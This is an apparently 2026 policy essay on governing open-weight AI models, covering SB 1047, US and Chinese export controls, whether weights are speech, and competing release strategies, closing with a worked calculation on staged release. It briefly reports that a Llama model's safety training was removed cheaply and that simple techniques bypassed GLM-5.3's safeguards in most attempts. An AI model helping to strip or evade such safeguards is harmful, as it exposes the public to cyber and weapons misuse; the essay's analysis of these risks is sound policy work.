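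California's legislature addressed this problem in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. But the final text defined a full shutdown to cover only the training, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Open-source developers had feared that looser wording would make them responsible for everyone's copies. Developers can't shut down other people's copies of published weights, so that duty would have effectively banned publishing them, which the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he didn't intend.

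SB 1047 made some provision for the other copies. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that people could trace harmful actions to the model or its derivatives. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut down the machines. The bill would have given part of the duty to companies that could see a copy running, but not to owners of private servers. Newsom's main objection was instead that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

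### Published weights in American export law

US export controls are federal rules on what may leave the country, and they can cover technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). But they exclude most published material. A program that anyone can download from a public website and pass on without restriction is generally outside the rules, apart from special provisions for encryption. A developer might therefore need a licence to send its weights privately to a laboratory in Shanghai, depending on the laboratory, but normally wouldn't need one to post the same weights publicly.

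In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created an export category for model weights, numbered 4E091, as part of a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but no published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this exclusion left most open-source development outside the controls. The exclusion is less paradoxical in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because there is little point in guarding a model when people can download a better one for free. As open models improved, the rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models.

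The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on November 19, 2026, as part of the regulation on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removed category 4E091 but kept some chip provisions.

The United States therefore no longer has an export category specifically for model weights, open or closed. The government can still send an individual company an order, as it did to Anthropic in June, though lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Khawam argues that export controls at certain chokepoints can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but that they do not restore a developer's control after publication.

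Congress or the bureau could remove the exclusion for published weights. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access. Export controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. Both objections are strong if the rule covers all open models, but weaker if it covers only a few very dangerous ones, because the rule would be meant to prevent open access to those.

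### The American debate over Chinese models

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so the American debate since July 2026 has been as much about importing models as exporting them. Shortly before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence.

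Putting a developer on that list doesn't stop Americans from using its models. Z.ai was already listed under its other name, Zhipu, when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology, but an American who downloads a free file isn't exporting anything. Financial sanctions could forbid all dealings with a company. However, the emergency-powers law behind most sanctions doesn't let the president ban the import of "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

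Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to a Lawfare article. Many have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run the models, and Microsoft rents out machines. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed later, but Anthropic did not. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting restrictions that would have much the same effect.

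The proposed restrictions have two justifications. One is how a company made its model, for instance by distilling Claude through false accounts or training on smuggled chips. The other is what people can do with the model once they have it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the first justification concerns fraud and smuggling, which would be just as wrong if the company kept the weights secret. A ban on downloads would punish that conduct indirectly, and much of the harm would fall on American users. The second justification does concern publication, but it applies equally to an American model with the same abilities. MacCarthy adds, against the industry campaign, that open models shouldn't be exempt from duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

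The government had not carried out its threats by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation and no general ban. American companies were improving their defences against distillation, and officials were restricting what government bodies may buy.

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The Homeland Security Committee concludes that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress paid $5 billion to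 "rip and replace" years after the first official warning. A renamed derivative of a model can be harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mast, because it may be hidden inside another product.

The committees also argue that the risk is growing. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committees conclude that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is only slightly less than six, and it is within the range of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July. The result is better evidence that the lag persisted through a large advance in closed models than that it shrank.

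The committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". A duty to list the models in a company's products would fall on the user of a copy, who can see it, rather than the developer, who can't. Criminals would not comply, but government contractors and power companies probably could. They might have to ask suppliers about the origins of models they had bought under another name.

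### China's rules for publishing abroad

By early July, Chinese officials were also discussing new limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, at meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in AI. Some observers took this as a final decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech.

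Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, so it evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable. Open release attracts investors and engineers to Chinese start-ups and spreads Chinese technology. It also helps companies that are short of chips, because other people can run the models on their own machines. Webster doubts that the government fears dissidents with private copies, since they would still have to reach the public through platforms that check identities and monitor messages. A serious threat of cyberattacks on China seems more likely to change the government's policy.

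On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The ministry would ban exports of some, including technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and require licences for others, including AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. Technology that companies had already published as open source would be exempt.

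The controls would apply only lightly to new open releases. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so companies can in effect publish as soon as they have filed. The promise presumably doesn't extend to prohibited technologies. The difficult case will be a general model that is good at writing malicious code, among many other things. If officials treat its weights as prohibited technology, a company could not publish it abroad at all, but if they don't, the prohibition will have little effect on open models.

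The Chinese ministry's proposal would require a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, although approval could be automatic if the Chinese company used its own cloud there. Foreigners who only send requests to the model through an API, an app or a website would be outside the controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports this distinction. The proposal controls the technology itself, whereas the American order of June treated letting a foreigner use Fable 5 as exporting it. China's approach better reflects how much control a company keeps, since a company can cut off a foreign customer's API access but can't retrieve a file.

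Public consultation on the proposal ended on November 15. Until final rules take effect, companies have to register covered exports in advance, giving the recipient, country, purpose and expected value. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to Chinese state television said companies could continue their business "as usual". So far, the system works more like a record of releases than a barrier to them. It can't track who receives an open model, because anyone who wants the model can get it. But the government now has a procedure it could use to delay or refuse a later release.

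### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights could also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. Federal appeals courts ruled in *Bernstein* (1999) and *Junger* (2000) that source code can be protected speech, although the *Bernstein* court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger*, the judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which still communicates to those who can.

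*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that this reasoning doesn't extend to weights. Programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Nobody learns how a model works by reading through trillions of numbers. Researchers do discover things by analysing weights, but that doesn't make the weights a message, any more than a geologist's analysis makes a rock a message.

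Another article in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that a language model itself has a clear claim to be "pure speech" because it models expression, unlike software that steers a machine. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) defends AI outputs on two grounds. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. The second ground applies more easily to weights, since those choices shape them. A ban on publishing weights would not stop people from receiving the model's answers if a hosted version remained available.

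Critics answer that editorial choices don't turn every output into somebody's speech. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. Salib likewise argues that AI outputs lack a protected speaker, but accepts weaker protection for tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. Such tools seem the most natural comparison for weights. A city may limit the volume of loudspeakers, but would have more trouble justifying a ban on owning them.

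The classification decides how much evidence the government needs. If weights were pure speech, a law aimed at their content would normally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. If judges treated weights as functional tools with some expressive value, the government might need only a substantial interest and a law reasonably tailored to it. The government could probably show a compelling interest in preventing biological weapons, but it would have more difficulty showing that banning one particular model was necessary if similar models were already available abroad. Evidence about marginal risk, which is still patchy, could therefore decide a court case.

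A licensing system raises a separate problem because officials would decide in advance whether somebody may publish a model. Courts distrust this kind of control, called prior restraint, more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. The damage from a dangerous open model would be hard to undo, which is a reason to act in advance, but an official could use the same power to block a model because its output expresses unwelcome political views.

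Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends including First Amendment protections in any licensing system. These could resemble the limits the Supreme Court set on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film banned, and prove there that the film was not protected speech. A similar rule for weights would allow a short delay for testing, but not a year-long wait for an official's decision.

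Even milder laws may be challenged in court. The First Amendment can also protect people from having to say something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that duties to disclose information about AI may face challenges on this ground, with California as an early test. If such challenges succeeded broadly, they could weaken even the duties that developers of open models can easily fulfil.

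### Duties that require seeing the copies

A developer can document and test a model, summarise its training data and register its release without knowing who will download it. But the duties to learn of incidents, monitor use and withdraw a model depend on the developer being able to see or control other people's copies.

Deadlines for reporting an incident start only once the developer learns of it. Suppose that a criminal uses a private copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital never finds out which model was involved. If the developer hears nothing, the 72 hours in New York or the fifteen days in California never begin. The developer hasn't broken the law, but the authorities don't get a report. A developer that searches criminal forums for misuse will find, and have to report, more incidents than a competitor that doesn't. The EU's Code reduces this problem by calling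 for some monitoring, but it can't give a developer access to the hospital's evidence or the criminal's computer.

SB 1047 would have required a shutdown only where the developer controlled the model. The AI Act provides for recalls without that limit, but in practice a developer can only stop distributing the model and ask others to stop. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could do more, because they receive the requests and can refuse them. To get use monitored or a dangerous model cut off, legislators would have to give those companies the duty, which still wouldn't cover people who run copies at home.

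## How much copying should be allowed if copies cannot be tracked?

No law can give a developer control over other people's copies, so the important decision comes before a model is published. Six positions on how much copying to allow have serious defenders, who disagree mostly about facts. A government could combine several of these positions.

### Allow copying and watch for danger

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, compared three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights, monitor open models and prepare to respond, or accept openness and perhaps promote it. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists arguments for and against each. The agency chose monitoring. According to Toh and Jain, it concluded that the evidence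 did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to respond as models improved.

This policy lets officials leave thousands of harmless models alone and focus on the few that might do great damage. NTIA feared that broad restrictions would slow research on safety and drive investment and talent abroad, while foreign developers kept publishing.

The companies that signed the industry letter of July 2026 now make a stronger claim, that open models improve security. They argue in the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models that broad access seems at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while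 developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Watching for warnings also seems an odd policy when copying can't be undone. If the warning is a serious attack with a copied model, the copies are already out. Defenders of the policy can reply that warnings should come earlier, from tests of hosted models, since the best of those are some months ahead of open ones. A government that sees a dangerous ability in a hosted model has those months to decide what to do about open models. That is a good reply if the government is ready to act, but so far the United States has repealed its only export category for model weights without replacing it.

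Dean Ball thinks open-weight models discourage investment in better ones, because a developer earns less from an expensive model when people can soon download something similar for free. Truth on the Market disagrees, citing Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does. Companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. The danger doesn't seem acute yet, since OpenRouter's traffic to the leading American closed models kept growing even as open models gained on them.

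### Judge each release by what it adds

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. Tse and colleagues adopt the same test, under which a model adds minimal risk if it offers only what people can already get cheaply and easily. As a decision rule, this test allows a developer to publish a model when copies of it would add little danger beyond what already exists.

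Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American company applied the rule to its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tested both models itself and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, because users of an open model can remove its refusals. Those versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than models people could already download, so the company published the weights.

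The answer can depend entirely on which models a new one is compared with. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks on real software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the company's new model GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for the open-weight Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's hosted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 therefore added a lot to what open models could do but nothing to what the best hosted model could do. Open models are usually the better baseline, though hosted models also matter somewhat because some attackers reach them through resellers.

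Small increases in risk also add up. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each looks acceptable. Suppose every developer may publish a model up to 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. Ten releases at that limit would make the most dangerous open model about 63% more dangerous, even though every developer had obeyed the rule. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel similarly complain that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a "moving target" and judged the result itself.

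Tse and colleagues reply that developers should periodically review whether the overall trend has changed where the threshold should be. A regulator could do this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2025, as well as with the latest models. Marginal risk would still be the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release a single model, because withholding a tenth model does nothing about the nine already released. It is a poor rule for a whole industry because developers can cite each release to justify the next.

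Tse and colleagues would test more capable models more thoroughly. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get an outside audit and the most thorough tests, while one far below them would get a simplified evaluation. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global, including in China, to be effective. Mandatory testing would address the developer's conflict of interest, but it would not settle how much added risk is too much.

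### Keep models above a threshold closed

Other writers would keep the most capable models closed even if these models added only a little risk. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended against releasing the most capable models without restrictions and proposed staged or gated access instead. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell likewise expect that restricting access to some abilities will become increasingly necessary.

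Toh and Jain turn this into three tiers. Models for learning would be openly available, even to anonymous users. Models for exploration, meaning research and product development, would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable. In the frontier tier, nobody outside the developer could download the weights, and only vetted organisations could use the models, with their activity logged. An independent body would assess each model's capability, its autonomy, the field it is for, and its intended use and demonstrated safety, then assign it to the strictest tier indicated by any of these. An agent that acts for long periods on delegated authority could therefore be placed in the frontier tier even if its test scores alone would put it in the middle one.

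Their best argument is that testing a published model reveals little about how its derivatives will behave. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 worth of computing. If someone attempted this through a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider could at least notice.

Such thresholds have the same weakness as limits on computing power, because a model with a given ability soon becomes cheap to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models, whatever they can do, and controlling one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can hope to control the most advanced models because few organisations can afford to train them. But the danger from terrorists or criminals comes from the particular ability, which keeps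 spreading. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The three tiers have the same problem. Toh and Jain describe the top tier as "at or near the frontier", but they also want to use tests of dangerous abilities to set where it begins. These criteria will diverge as better models appear, because last year's top model will no longer be near the frontier but will be just as good at helping an attacker. Thresholds based on size can also miss serious harms. NTIA points out that people make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models too small to count as "dual-use" under its threshold of 10 billion parameters.

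Supporters can reply that a temporary restriction is still useful, and that a developer may be able to withhold only the dangerous ability, not the whole model. The most promising method is to remove hazardous texts from the training data so the model never learns their contents. Tse and colleagues report that models trained this way resist attempts to restore the missing knowledge much better than models corrected after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. But such a model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The method also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model may need particular laboratory findings to help with a pathogen but can learn to attack software from ordinary programming skills.

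### Release in stages

Staged release postpones the decision whether to publish a model's weights until the developer knows more. Thinking Machines describes a possible sequence. Selected defenders first use the hosted model to find weaknesses and repair their systems, and vetted defenders may then fine-tune it for defence. Trusted safety researchers get access to its internal workings. The public can use it under monitoring, and the developer publishes the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supports doing so.

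The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, gives the decision more structure. It considers where people will run a model, who might misuse it, and what a skilled team could make it do after removing its safeguards. It then weighs these against how well society could withstand the harm. The same model can therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable two years later, when defences have improved. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

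| Zone | Risk after foreseeable modifications | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable with precautions | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The yellow zone is a poor fit for open-weight models because its main precautions are customer checks, monitoring and limits on access. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these largely stop working once the weights are public, so a model can't stay in the yellow zone after publication. The stages are useful because they give the developer time to find out whether the model belongs in the green or red zone.

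Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of the method. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. It had trained the model to find software flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than expected. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to delay the weights by two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), said that, as far as they knew, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay.

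Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, with a minimum size of 217 gigabytes. That is only about 2.3 bits for each of the model's 753 billion parameters, but still far too much for an ordinary home computer.

A US government testing centre later called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their finding is plausible because safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. In tests by the security company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,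 researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

The two-week delay was too short for most hospitals or power companies to change much. Z.ai also announced the delay's length in advance, so the trial could affect the decision only if the company was willing to miss its own date. The delay looks more useful as the end of a longer period in which defenders could find and fix flaws. Anthropic had given trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview in the spring, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so some of the flaws that GLM-5.3 could have exploited may have been fixed before anyone downloaded it.

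A more general problem with staging is that the developer loses customers and attention with every delay. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should move a model to the next stage. Without a standard set beforehand, a company under pressure can easily decide the evidence is good enough. The best remedy is to let outsiders write the standard and check the results. Z.ai helped write the framework that cites Z.ai's own release as a good example, so neither can count as an independent check on the other.

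### Accept that abilities spread, and use the delay

Toner agrees that AI may help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, but thinks that trying to indefinitely stop a dangerous ability from spreading would fail and would greatly reduce people's freedom. She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival in models that anyone can get. During that time, everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do. Software companies can build the new ability into defensive tools, and governments can help hospitals and power companies prepare. For biological threats, Toner suggests stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens.

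To lengthen the buffer, Toner supports having developers delay publication for a while, as long as nobody mistakes the delay for a permanent solution. Better forecasts would also help, because defenders could begin preparing before the ability arrived. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Anderljung and other researchers call such adaptation a crucial complement to restrictions, so this position is compatible with the previous ones.

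Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that for years free tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders used those tools too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. They admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and small government offices are at real risk now.

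The main objection is that the buffer may be too short. In July, AISI measured a buffer of four to seven months for cyberattacks. If a hospital network needs two years to replace its old equipment, a six-month buffer leaves it exposed for eighteen months, and adding two months to the buffer would reduce that only to sixteen. An accurate forecast a year ahead would help much more. Toner concedes that several new threats within a few years could overwhelm this strategy, and that a new technique might suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking.

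Amodei's worry about biology is harder to answer, because a good defence may take longer to build than any realistic delay would allow. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make those harder to get without knowing which models people have. This is a good argument for starting work on such checks now, but it doesn't show that they would be ready before the models are. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that the US government is good at the slow, shared work that resilience requires.

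### Regulate users and companies instead of copies

Since nobody can track every copy of a model, a government might regulate what people do with the copies and the companies whose services they use. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides the work of reducing risk among model developers, those who adapt models, hosting services and application makers. To reduce sexual images made without consent, for example, developers can screen training data, hosts can refuse models designed to make such images, application makers can add filters and ways to report abuse, and social media platforms can limit how far the images spread.

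Truth on the Market argues that companies that provide access to models may be able to prevent abuse at the lowest cost, because they can notice it long before a regulator could. Its argument is mainly about distillation, but it also applies to a company that runs an open-weight model for customers.

This approach also puts the burden on people who cause harm. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress passed a narrower law, which applied to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime by providing such instructions. A similar law on AI would punish someone who fine-tuned a model for a known fraudster, without restricting the model's weights.

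But no hosting company can see what an offender does with a private copy, and punishment deters only people who expect to be caught. Partnership on AI adds that when many companies share the responsibility, sometimes none of them fulfills it. The reply is that most crimes eventually involve somebody else. A fraudster needs a way to receive money, and someone building a biological weapon may need to order DNA. Police can investigate those steps without identifying the model. This works fairly well for fraud, where they can often act after the first few victims, but when a single attack could kill thousands of people, the checks have to stop the first attack.

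### What a trial is worth: an illustration

A simple calculation shows when a developer should publish at once and when it should wait. The numbers are invented. Consider two periods of equal length, and suppose that:

- letting people copy the model adds a benefit b in each period, compared with only hosting it;
- with probability p, the model is dangerous, and copies then do harm h in each period;
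- a hosted trial lasts one period, does no harm, and reveals the danger, if there is one, with probability r.

If the trial reveals a danger, the developer keeps the model closed. Otherwise it publishes the weights. The average results are:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | b − ph | b − ph |
| Hold a trial first | 0 | (1 − pr)b − p(1 − r)h |

The last entry works as follows. The trial stops the release with probability pr, so people get the benefit of copying with probability 1 − pr. Copies do harm only if the model is dangerous and the trial missed it, which has probability p(1 − r). Publishing at once is better if:

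2b − 2ph > (1 − pr)b − p(1 − r)h

Moving the benefits to one side and the harms to the other gives (1 + pr)b > p(1 + r)h, and therefore:

b/h > p(1 + r) ÷ (1 + pr)

Suppose the probability p that the model is dangerous is 0.1. If the trial reveals nothing, r is 0, and publishing at once is the better choice only if the benefit exceeds 0.10 of the possible harm. If the trial reveals every danger, the benefit must exceed 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18, of the harm. With a benefit of 15 and a harm of 100, publishing at once gives 2 × (15 − 10) = 10 on average, while a perfect trial followed by publication gives 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. If the trial catches only half of all dangers, waiting gives 9.25, so the developer should publish at once.

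If the benefit of publishing the model is less than about 5% of the harm, the developer should keep it closed, even after a clean result from the same half-reliable trial.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the principle in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. Development can't be undone, but land left alone can still be built on later. If better information is on the way, keeping that option has value even for a person who doesn't mind risk. In the example, the bar rises from 0.10 to 0.18 only because copies can't be recalled. If they could be, and if the developer learned as much from the first period of copying as from a trial, the bar would stay at 0.10, because the developer could publish at once and withdraw the model when a danger appeared.

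With two equal periods, waiting looks like a large sacrifice because the trial takes up half the time. If n periods of copying follow a trial of one period, the bar becomes p(1 + nr) ÷ (1 + npr). For a two-week trial of a model that people would use for a year, n is 25. Even if the trial had only a 10% chance of revealing a danger, the bar would rise from 0.10 to 0.28. A short trial can be worthwhile even if it usually misses the danger, provided the developer would keep the model closed after a bad result.

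### When someone else has an equivalent model

Both b and h measure what copying this model adds, so both shrink when people can get an equivalent model elsewhere. If 80% of honest users and 80% of attackers would use another model instead, the benefit b falls from 15 to 3 and the harm h from 100 to 20. The ratio is still 0.15, so the best choice stays the same, but the advantage of waiting for a perfect trial falls from 3.5 to 0.7, so the decision matters much less.

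The benefit and the harm usually won't shrink equally. If half of the honest users but 90% of attackers would otherwise use a foreign model, the benefit is 7.5 and the harm 10, and the developer should publish. But if honest users already have open models that are nearly as good, and the new one would be the first that anyone could download to build serious cyberattacks, the benefit might be 1.5 and the harm 100, which is far below the bar.

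If a rival will certainly publish an equivalent model at the end of the trial, the developer's choice also affects only the first period, and the bar drops back to 0.10 however good the trial is. Two developers can therefore both publish early because each expects the other to. A rule that covered both would make waiting valuable again, which is a reason for common standards and for including China in them.

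A trial can be useful even when the developer learns nothing from it, provided defenders use the time to prepare. If their preparations halve the harm in the second period, and they wouldn't have prepared after an immediate release, the bar is 0.15 instead of 0.10 when r is 0.

Each of the six positions relies on a different fact, which corresponds to a different part of the calculation:

| Position | Fact it depends on most | Part of the calculation |
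|---|---|---|
| Allow copying and watch | Governments can recognise a danger in hosted models and act before open ones catch up | ph stays small compared with b |
| Judge what each release adds | People can already download something equivalent | h shrinks more than b |
| Keep the most dangerous models closed | Other developers with the same ability also hold back | h is so large that b/h stays below the bar |
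| Release in stages | The trial can find the danger, and the developer would act on it | r is well above 0 |
| Use the delay | Defenders can finish their preparations in time | Waiting lowers the later h |
| Regulate users and companies | Misuse passes through a company or leaves evidence | h falls while b hardly changes |
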